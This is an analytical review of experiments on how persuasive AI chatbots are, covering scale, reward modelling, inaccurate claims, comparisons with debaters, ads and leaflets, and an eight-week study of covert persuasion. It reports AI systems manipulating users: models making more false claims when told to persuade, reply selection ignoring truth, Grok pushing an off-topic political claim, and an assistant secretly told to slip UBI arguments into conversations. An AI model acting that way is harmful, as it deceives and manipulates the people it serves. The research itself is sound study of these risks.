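One measure of a model's scale is the computation used in its initial training, which grows with the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. The largest models in these experiments probably took tens of thousands of times as much computation to train as the smallest.

Companies also train their models in different ways. The cleanest comparison is therefore between open models, which anyone can download, because the researchers could train them all to hold conversations in the same way. In the first experiment, the smallest open model shifted opinion by 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7. On average, a tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points (interval 1.4 to 2.3).

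Among models that their developers had prepared for release, scale made no clear difference to persuasiveness (0.3 points for each tenfold increase, interval −1.2 to 1.9). OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), which are both probably much larger. It also shifted opinion more than the August 2024 version (8.6), which is probably the same size.

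Averaged over all the conditions in that experiment, the newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one. By comparison, the trend across all the models predicts a gain of 3.2 points from using 100 times as much computation as the largest models of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that future gains are more likely to come from post-training, the adjustments developers make after a model's initial training. This is plausible, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the two versions, or the scale of these models. The supplement's estimate of the computation behind GPT-4o is four times the main paper's.

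### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also post-trained models to be more persuasive. In one method, supervised fine-tuning, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Reward modelling worked better. The researchers used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict, from a conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the person saw only the one that the second model scored highest. This process didn't change the chatbot itself. The second model scored replies only on how persuasive they were likely to be, not on whether they were true.

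This filter added 2.3 points to the effect of the open models. For a small version of Meta's Llama, the effect rose from 5.9 points to 9.0, the 51% increase reported in the paper's abstract. For commercial models, it rose only 0.6 points from 9.8, or about 6%. Their draft replies may have been too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

The paper's press release, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025), credits both fine-tuning and reward modelling for gains in persuasiveness of up to 51%, but fine-tuning alone had almost no effect.

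With the filter, the small Llama model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that people with little computing power could use such methods to build persuasive chatbots without a large company's safeguards. The concern is reasonable, but the filter was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. The experiments don't show how well a small model would work as the filter.

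### Instructions and personal details

For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of eight sets of instructions. The basic set only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, while the others described one or more strategies. The table gives effects in points compared with the basic instructions.

| Strategy | Effect, all experiments | Effect, third experiment | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
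|---|---|---|---|
| Information: give many facts and much evidence | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Free choice among all the strategies | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate: use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling: share experiences and build a narrative | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the person's own values | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
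| Deep canvassing: draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |
| Basic instructions | – | – | 4.3 |

The information instructions shifted opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from the basic instructions. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than no strategy. They may still work well for human campaigners, because a voter may care less about being heard by a machine than by a person at the door, and a language model has no personal experiences to share.

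The advantage of the information instructions may also depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instructions on four models in August 2025, in an experiment with 12,988 people about the US minimum wage and college tuition for immigrants. Overall, the instructions did not make the models more persuasive. They made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 less persuasive, with support for its side rising by 12.7 percentage points instead of 17.1. Chen and colleagues report that, across this experiment and a second one with newer models, the instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive but the GPT models less so.

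Some models may already rely on facts without being told to, as the election chatbots did, so the instructions would add little. But that would not explain why GPT-4.1 did worse. Chen and colleagues also covered only two issues, compared with 707 in the British experiments.

Personal details made much less difference than instructions. The researchers randomly decided whether a model received them, and tried three ways of using them: adding the person's first rating and explanation to the instructions, fine-tuning models on conversations that included personal details, and giving the details to the reward model. The last two methods also used facts such as age, education, party and trust in AI. Across all three, personalization added 0.4 points (interval 0.2 to 0.6), and no method added more than 1 point.

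This is good evidence against the idea that AI persuasion depends on detailed profiles of voters, but it only concerns details the model received separately from the conversation. Every chatbot could still respond to what the person typed, which is also a kind of personalization.

### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think many of these results arose because people change their minds more when an AI gives them more information. They had GPT-4o count the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight sets of instructions, the number of claims had a correlation of 0.77 with persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. The correlation is very uncertain (interval 0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight sets to compare, but the estimate per claim is more precise (0.23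 to 0.38).

Across every combination of model, training, instructions and personalization, information density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion, and for 75% among commercial models alone. These percentages apply to differences between versions of the chatbot, not to why one person changed their mind and another, talking to the same version, did not.

The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's instructions, but not the number of claims it made. An instruction to provide lots of evidence may also make replies longer, more confident or more expert in tone, and any of these could persuade people. So the correlation doesn't prove that the facts themselves changed people's beliefs.

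Chatbots that made more claims were not always more persuasive. In the third experiment, the norms instructions produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic ones but were slightly less persuasive. With the information instructions, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and shifted opinion by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 claims and shifted it by 15.5.

Reward modelling is the clearest exception. In the open models, it added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, these would add about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.3 points. Most of the gain probably came from something else, such as which claims the model used or how it expressed them.

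Participants' impressions support the researchers' explanation. The instructions that made people feel they had learned a lot were also more persuasive, so the pattern doesn't depend on GPT-4o's counting. But people may also say they learned a lot because they changed their minds.

Experiments that directly restricted what the AI could say provide better evidence. The election experiments did this, and so did *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), where limiting the AI's output reduced its persuasiveness to human levels. These results make it likely that content matters, though neither restriction changed only the number of claims.

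### A written message and a month's delay

In the first and third experiments, some people read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. A message by GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it shifted opinion by 2.9 points more. The paper gives this advantage as 41%, but its figures imply about 48%. For GPT-4.5, the message shifted opinion by 6.9 points, and the conversation by 3.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues contrast this clear advantage for conversation with the results of a smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025).

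The conversation may have done better because people could raise objections and get answers. But nine minutes of conversation probably also contained much more than 200 words of argument, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dialogue from the effect of more material.

The advantage also seems to have been short-lived. A month after the first experiment, the researchers asked people for their opinions again.

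| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | Immediate effect | Effect after a month | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8.8 points | 3.2 points | 36% |
| Written message | 6.1 points | 3.0 points | 50% |

A month later, the effects of the conversation and the written message were both still clearly above zero, but they were almost the same size. A campaign that cares about opinions on election day might therefore do nearly as well with a short message as with a conversation, unless the conversation takes place shortly before the vote. The paper's main text reports only that 36% of the conversation's effect remained, or 42% for a second conversation in the same experiment. The month-later result for the written message is in the supplement.

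The researchers did no follow-up on the larger effects of the more persuasive models and methods in the later experiments, so nobody knows whether those effects would fade in the same way.

### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search scored the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. The researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate, and 81% of claims met this rather lenient standard. The third experiment shows how the information instructions affected four models:

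| Model | Instructions | Effect on opinion | Claims per conversation | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Other | 8.5 points | 2.9 | 90% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Information | 10.4 points | 10.9 | 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | Other | 10.5 points | 8.3 | 82% |
| GPT-4.5 | Information | 15.5 points | 22.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Other | 11.8 points | 9.4 | 78% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Information | 15.4 points | 27.8 | 62% |
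| Grok-3 | Other | 9.0 points | 13.0 | 73% |
| Grok-3 | Information | 11.8 points | 35.3 | 45% |

All four models became more persuasive and less accurate. Under either kind of instructions, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also more persuasive and less accurate than its predecessor. Among the open models, reward modelling lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning, which had barely affected persuasion, raised that share by 4.9 points.

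To estimate what a campaign could achieve by combining the best methods, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These shifted opinion by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who had initially disagreed with the AI's position, the shift was 26.1 points. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these 500 conversations, and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations. That works out to about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one overall.

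More persuasive models are not always less accurate, though. Among open models given the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, and the share of accurate claims rose from 40% for the smallest to 74% for the largest. In the third experiment, reward modelling also made the commercial models slightly more persuasive without a detectable loss of accuracy. Hackenburg and Margetts therefore overgeneralize when they say that more persuasive models tend to be less accurate. The trade-off is clearest when someone tells an already capable model to make many more claims.

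The accuracy scores also have limits. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the AI's messages, and their average ratings correlated at 0.84 with the automated scores. But all the messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the table, so the check provides little evidence of how well the scoring works for Grok-3. The scores also varied between experiments, so comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons across experiments. With the information instructions, 56% of GPT-4.5's claims counted as accurate in the second experiment and 72% in the third.

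### Whether false claims persuade

The trade-off could arise because false claims are more persuasive than true ones, since a model can invent a statistic that fits its argument exactly. Inaccuracy could instead be a by-product of the instructions. A model told to provide 25 facts about a minor policy may run out of accurate ones and add false ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether lying makes a chatbot more persuasive by telling the largest Llama model to use made-up information. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points smaller than with the ordinary information instructions, a difference that could be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 0.3). However, the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, too small a change for the test to reveal much.

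Among conditions with similar total numbers of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive in any of the experiments. In the third experiment, an additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and an additional inaccurate claim with only 0.01 points more.

These results favour the by-product explanation, but the researchers did not randomly vary accuracy on its own. A model that makes more errors may also argue less well in other ways. The small open models, for example, were both inaccurate and unpersuasive. The results also do not mean that participants recognized the false claims.

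Falsehoods may also help some positions more than others. Both sides of an ordinary policy debate usually have plenty of true facts to draw on, while conspiracy theories usually have far fewer. This may be why telling an AI that promoted conspiracy theories to be accurate cut its effect by more than half.

### Too many claims to check

Participants responded better to information than to stories or appeals to their values, which one could take as good news about voters. In *Language models are persuasive*, a response to this paper and the election experiments, Stafford calls the models' persuasiveness "a good thing". *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, points out that people need reliable information about many positions to meet the ideal of changing their minds because of the better argument. Participants in these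 experiments heard an AI argue for one position, and the most persuasive methods often gave them less reliable information.

Participants also had little chance to check the chatbot's claims. With the information instructions, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation. That is one every 20 seconds in a conversation of average length, including the time the person spends typing, and looking up a single statistic would usually take longer.

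Making many claims is not manipulative in itself. People accept most of what they read in an encyclopaedia, and a long, well-researched report also contains more claims than most readers will check. A participant who doubted an important claim could ask the AI about it or look it up later.

But the number of claims affects what the listener relies on. A listener who hears three claims may be able to examine how they bear on the policy and judge the argument for herself, but one who hears 28 has to take most of them on trust. Claims she has no time to weigh are reasons only in a weak sense, and offering them falls short of what Susser and colleagues call persuasion. She could still meet Scanlon's condition for autonomy if she has good independent grounds for trusting the AI.

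The accuracy results make such grounds hard to find. Under the information instructions, 38% of this model's claims were inaccurate, and a user who can't see the instructions has no easy way to know that they have changed. Someone who has found a chatbot reliable in everyday use might reasonably trust it in a political conversation too, but if its instructions have changed, that experience is a poor guide to how far to trust it.

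Reward modelling raises a further problem because it chooses replies only by how much they are likely to change someone's opinion. If a bad reason scores higher than a good one, the person gets the bad one. As with the vote-winning program imagined earlier, this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. But if manipulation means influencing people without caring whether you show them genuine reasons, using this method would be manipulative even when the selected reply was true.

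## Chatbots against expert persuaders, advertisements and written messages

Comparing a persuasive chatbot with an unrelated chat can't show whether AI is unusually persuasive, since a leaflet or a well-informed neighbour might have changed people's beliefs just as much. For a while there was little sign that AI was more persuasive than people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies in which AIs were about as persuasive as humans on average, though the results varied widely.

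### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Newer models have done better, and against much stronger opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, another study led by Hackenburg, reports four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. A website then paired them in real time with a human or an AI that argued for the proposal. They chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The persuasive AIs included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which were instructed to provide plenty of information.

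All the human persuaders except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and selected laypeople also earned more for each conversation the closer their effect came to the AI's. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
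|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Came through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the issues and had eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
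| Coached debaters | 43 | The same, plus eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The coached debaters were members of the original team who returned for the second experiment. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review how much each of their conversations had changed people's views, and see what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims.

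When each group of debaters is compared with the AI in its own experiment, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after. The debaters' own effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (interval −0.5 to 2.5), and the rest of the narrowing seems to have come from the AI doing slightly worse in the second experiment. Coaching looks almost useless in the table because the table compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment, but everyone else with the AI's average across experiments.

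No individual human clearly matched the AI. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 4.0 points below the AI's. The statistical method pulls each person's estimate towards the group's average, which is sensible when someone has had only ten or twenty conversations but can hide an exceptionally persuasive person. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone would produce if every human were as persuasive as the AI.

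The contest suited the AI in some ways. It took place entirely in writing, while canvassers usually talk to people. The researchers blocked pasting to keep out text written by other AIs, but a real campaigner could paste in a prepared answer. They also stopped the humans from typing while waiting for a reply. The persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, so the results may not apply to persuasion by a friend or a family doctor.

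### Holding the AI to human speed

In ordinary use, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and started in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore added an AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and pace, with a target of 51 words per reply and a delay of about 92 seconds.

Imposing the delay was easy, but the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers adjusted the limit each day to move the overall average toward the target. For example, if the first 40% of conversations had averaged 60 words per reply, they would ask for 45 words in the rest, because 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51. The final average was 55 words.

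At this pace, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI was also 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one, so the AI's advantage seems to depend on how much it can write and how fast. The researchers shortened and delayed the replies together, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Testing long replies sent slowly, or short ones sent instantly, would separate the two effects.

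The researchers think the amount of information matters most, as in Hackenburg's earlier experiments. The restriction cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points.

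But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The reported increase implies that the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, so they were as persuasive as the restricted AI with less than half as many. Removing two-thirds of the AI's claims removed only about 30% of its effect. Perhaps the first few claims produce most of the effect, or perhaps the debaters chose theirs better.

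The restriction also left the two sides slightly unequal, because it matched the length of each message but not the number of messages. Conversations averaged 6.4 turns with the restricted AI and 4.7 with the coached debaters. Multiplying average message length by average turns gives roughly 350 words per conversation for the AI and 280 for the debaters. With equal totals, the debaters might have been slightly more persuasive.

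### Real donations

People can agree with a proposal without giving up any money, so the fourth experiment measured donations. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children. Participants talked with a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6 or a control chatbot, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to present concrete facts about what donations achieve, a strategy that had worked in earlier research.

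The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control conversation (interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The AI was therefore more than three times as effective, but this ratio is much less certain than the 14.7 pence difference between the two effects (11.3 to 18.1). If that difference is right, the AI could have been about two to eleven times as effective, depending on where in its interval the canvassers' true effect lies.

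Most participants would probably find it easier to give away part of a bonus they had just received than to set up a monthly payment, and monthly payments may be what charities want most. Claude also had a strategy chosen from research, so the experiment compares a model that had a good plan with canvassers who used their own experience.

The AI's advantage mostly faded within months. In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers offered people from the donation experiment another £1 and could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. People from the policy experiments rated the proposals again after five to ten months. Among those who returned, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4) was small but statistically clear.

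### Campaign advertisements

A campaign deciding whether to use a chatbot would probably compare it with advertising. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which reports two experiments with 10,417 people. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described undocumented students who could not afford college. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real 30- to 60-second advertisements on three issues.

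In the 2026 benchmark with 19,145 people, Chen and colleagues found that four newer models were more persuasive than advertisements. The models raised support for the same tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The researchers had to estimate the second figure because a technical fault had replaced the advertisement with a blank page. They took the 9.7-point effect from their 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the participants. Without the adjustment, the chatbots' lead would be about half as large.

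Chen and colleagues credit the improvement to more capable models, which is probably part of the explanation, but they had also changed the instructions. The 2025 chatbots had advice based on training for door-to-door canvassers, such as listening actively and building rapport, and typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. The 2026 chatbots had either no advice on how to persuade or instructions to provide information, and typically wrote 614 words. Similar canvassing instructions had made models less persuasive in the British experiments on policy issues, so dropping them may have helped.

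Differences between models were smaller than the models' lead over the advertisement. On tuition, the effects ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. In a second experiment in November 2025, which included no advertisement, a Claude model again had the largest average effect (18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Grok 4 the smallest (11.8). But the ranking depended on the instructions. When simply told to persuade, GPT-5 moved people by 20.4 points and Claude by 17.4. With the information instructions, Claude moved them by 20.3 points and GPT-5 by 11.0.

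All of these experiments paid participants for their attention. In their 2025 framework, Chen and colleagues point out that a campaign must get voters to receive a message before they can accept it. They estimate that persuading one person costs about $100 with advertisements and $48 to $74 with a chatbot. They assumed that an advertisement on YouTube has only 1% of the effect it has in an experiment, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed, but made no such reduction for the chatbot. The experts' median estimate of 14% would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per person, far less than with the chatbot.

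Reach is an even bigger problem for chatbots. When the researchers advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 to talk with their chatbot, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the AI's lead over professionals probably does not extend outside the lab, and Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence that it does. The lack of evidence is only a weak argument against such a lead, because a campaign with a successful chatbot might well not disclose it. But a chatbot that few people choose to talk to will not change many votes, and persuasive conversations are rare in ordinary chatbot use.

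### A generic message or a leaflet

In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 is more persuasive when it tailors its message or holds a conversation than when it writes one generic message for everyone. The experiments covered two American controversies, immigration and how much teachers' political views should influence what happens in the classroom. About 1,800 people took part in each experiment. Some read a generic argument against their own view, and some read an argument tailored to their personal details. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the AI either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for change.

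The generic message, the tailored message and the direct argument had similar effects. Motivational interviewing was often the weakest, although the researchers had expected it to do best and the generic message to do worst. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 points. The experiments could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 1.5 to 2 points, so they don't rule out a small benefit from tailoring or conversation. The conversations lasted a few minutes at most. In the later British experiments, longer conversations had a larger effect than a written message, but the advantage was brief.

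Health agencies have had years to improve their written messages. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, tested GPT-4o against government leaflets about the vaccine for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers. They randomly assigned 1,297 parents whose children were, or might be, unvaccinated to a leaflet, one of two chatbots or nothing. Parents had to spend at least three minutes on the leaflet or the chatbot. Both chatbots were given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, but one was limited to three sentences per reply.

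| Effect on intention to vaccinate | Immediately (95% interval) | After 45 days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Government leaflet | 13.5 points (9.2 to 17.8) | 5.9 points (2.1 to 9.7) |
| Chatbot with ordinary replies | 12.1 points (7.6 to 16.7) | 3.7 points (−0.1 to 7.5) |
| Chatbot with short replies | 8.4 points (4.3 to 12.5) | 3.0 points (−0.7 to 6.6) |

Sehgal and colleagues conclude that only the leaflet had a lasting effect. After 45 days, however, the ordinary chatbot's effect only just missed statistical significance, and the gap between it and the leaflet could easily be due to chance. The evidence supports concluding that the chatbot was no better than the leaflet, but not that it was worse. Neither had a detectable effect on how many parents reported vaccinating their child. In the chatbot groups, 72 parents opened the survey but left before giving their rating, compared with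 20 in the other two groups.

A larger trial had similar results. In *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, 7,368 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about the vaccine, read a government brochure or had an unrelated conversation. The AI raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and the brochure by 8.0. For daughters, the AI raised intentions by 7.7 points and the brochure by 5.5. Neither difference between the AI and the brochure was statistically significant.

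Chatbots look far better when the comparison group doesn't get a leaflet. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Chinese parents access to a chatbot for two weeks. By the end, 7.1% had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents who got only the usual local promotion. This result is valuable to a health agency, particularly because it concerns behaviour, but it doesn't show that parents needed a chatbot rather than more information of any kind. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior researcher on the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* that comparing a chatbot to nothing "isn't really a fair test".

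### Why the comparisons disagree

The AI was more persuasive than champion debaters but no more persuasive than a leaflet, which makes sense given how much text each side provided. The text totals for the debaters are rough because they are the product of average message length and average number of turns.

| Comparison | Text from the AI | Alternative | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | About 1,900 words | About 280 words | 4.1 points |
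| Coached debaters, with the AI held to human speed | About 350 words | About 280 words | 0.0 points |
| Tuition advertisement, 2026 | 614 words | 30 to 60 seconds of video | 6.8 points |
| Teacher's video, 2025 | 258 words | 3 minutes of video | None detectable |
| Advertisements, 2025 | 281 words | 30 to 60 seconds of video | None detectable |
| HPV leaflet, ordinary replies | 821 words | 589 to 680 words | −1.4 points |
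| HPV leaflet, short replies | 373 words | 589 to 680 words | −5.1 points |

The AI did best where it supplied far more material than its rival. Where the amounts were closer, its lead disappeared, and with short replies it did worse than the leaflet. The 2025 advertisements fit this pattern less well, since they probably contained fewer words than the chatbot's side of the conversation and still did as well. The studies also differ in their topics, models and measures, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, it makes the AI's lead over debaters risky to quote as a general measure of its skill, since an expert who could hand over a well-written briefing might have done better than one who had to type.

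### Whether a faster persuader threatens autonomy

If the AI is more persuasive only because it writes more, its advantage may seem to have little to do with autonomy. Few people would say that a voter loses her autonomy by talking to a champion debater, and an AI working at a debater's pace was no more persuasive than a debater. The experiments show no sign of a special technique for bypassing people's judgement. In ordinary use, the AI mainly adds more material, and people who have heard more arguments are often better able to decide.

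This is a good argument, but it assumes that the debaters' own influence was acceptable. Humans can manipulate people as well as persuade them, and both score well in a contest that measures only how far opinions moved. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, notes how easily people confuse manipulation with persuasion.

The AI's speed may also make its reasons harder to inspect. A human debater who takes a minute and a half to write two or three sentences gives the other person time to think of an objection. The AI's nearly 300 words arrive at once, so the reader has to pause to think of one. Participants could reread the text on the screen, but the website ended the conversation if they did nothing for four minutes. The researchers acknowledge that the speed of the replies may have left people less opportunity to evaluate the AI's claims. If so, the researchers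 would expect the AI's effects to fade faster than the humans', which did not happen. This is only mildly reassuring, because both effects had almost disappeared by the follow-up.

At the same error rate, an AI that makes 37 claims per conversation makes about eight times as many false claims as a debater who makes fewer than five. Participants did not seem to notice inaccuracy, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling well informed as accurate ones, and about as strongly associated with persuasion. In Hackenburg's earlier experiments, by contrast, inaccurate claims added almost nothing to persuasion.

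Whether the AI's advantage is compatible with people's autonomy therefore depends partly on why more claims persuade people, which the researchers can't yet say. Each claim may give people another reason to weigh, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People would be responding to reasons in both cases, but they may instead treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. Researchers could test this by having an AI fill its long replies with the same few points in different words. If those replies were as persuasive as 37 separate claims, the extra persuasion would come from the amount of text rather than the reasons in it.

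## Eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers arranged a conversation about a particular belief and paid people to take part. A company that runs a popular assistant could instead instruct it to secretly slip arguments into conversations that people start for their own reasons, such as planning a household budget.

Something like this happened in May 2025 with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. For about a day, Grok answered unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often raises. According to Newsday (2025), the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", and Grok replied with a passage about attacks on white farmers. xAI said an employee had changed Grok's instructions without authorization, and it began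 publishing the instructions so outsiders could check them.

If this was an attempt at covert persuasion, it was easy to notice, because Grok made nearly identical points whatever people asked. When one user asked why it was obsessed with the topic, it replied that its creators had instructed it to bring the topic up, SpaceDaily reported. Golbeck suspected that a mistake had made the topic appear much more often than intended. A more careful instruction might have gone unnoticed and still changed people's views. To test this possibility, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own assistant in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

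### An assistant with a private goal

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The study's assistant resembled ChatGPT and offered web search, voice conversations and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers asked participants who already used another assistant to bring over a summary of their preferences from it.

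For the first four weeks, participants earned small payments for using the assistant for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. The researchers wanted them to get used to and trust it, as people do with the assistants they normally use. Average trust rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

On 4 August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups. For 1,422 people, they instructed the assistant to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The other two groups, of 1,106 and 632 people, kept an ordinary version. Over the next eight weeks, everyone earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations, on any subject. In the final survey, the group of 632 had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their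 view on UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

Velez and colleagues chose UBI because persuasion had a good chance of working on it. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits easily into conversations about jobs, money or automation. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a nonprofit that has studied basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

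The secret instruction, headed "Private confidential goals", told the assistant to watch for conversations that already touched on subjects such as taxes or poverty, explain what UBI is, and then make the case for or against it in one or two sentences. The assistant was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if there was no natural opening. Another model checked whether each mention sounded forced. If a forced mention came in the last paragraph of a reply, the software deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it.

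### Eight weeks compared with one conversation

The final survey measured attitudes with three questions, such as whether the government should pay every adult about $1,500 a month. The covert group is compared with both groups that had used the ordinary assistant, using answers given before anyone had the survey conversation. People who had the overt conversation are compared with those who had used the ordinary assistant and then chatted about autumn.

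| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 2,566 | 1,406 |
| Effect in standard deviation units (95% interval) | 0.034 (about 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote (95% interval) | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

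The covert effect is very small and may not exist. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant because they had registered a one-sided test, which looks only for movement in the direction the assistant argued. In a two-sided test, it would be at the usual threshold for significance. They also asked one of the three questions every week during the treatment, and the covert group never differed detectably from the others.

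The 1-point shift on the yes-or-no item is not distinguishable from zero, so it does not support the claim that the overt conversation was 21 times as effective. The ratio of about ten in standard deviation units is also imprecise, because the interval for the covert effect runs from zero to about a fifth of the overt effect.

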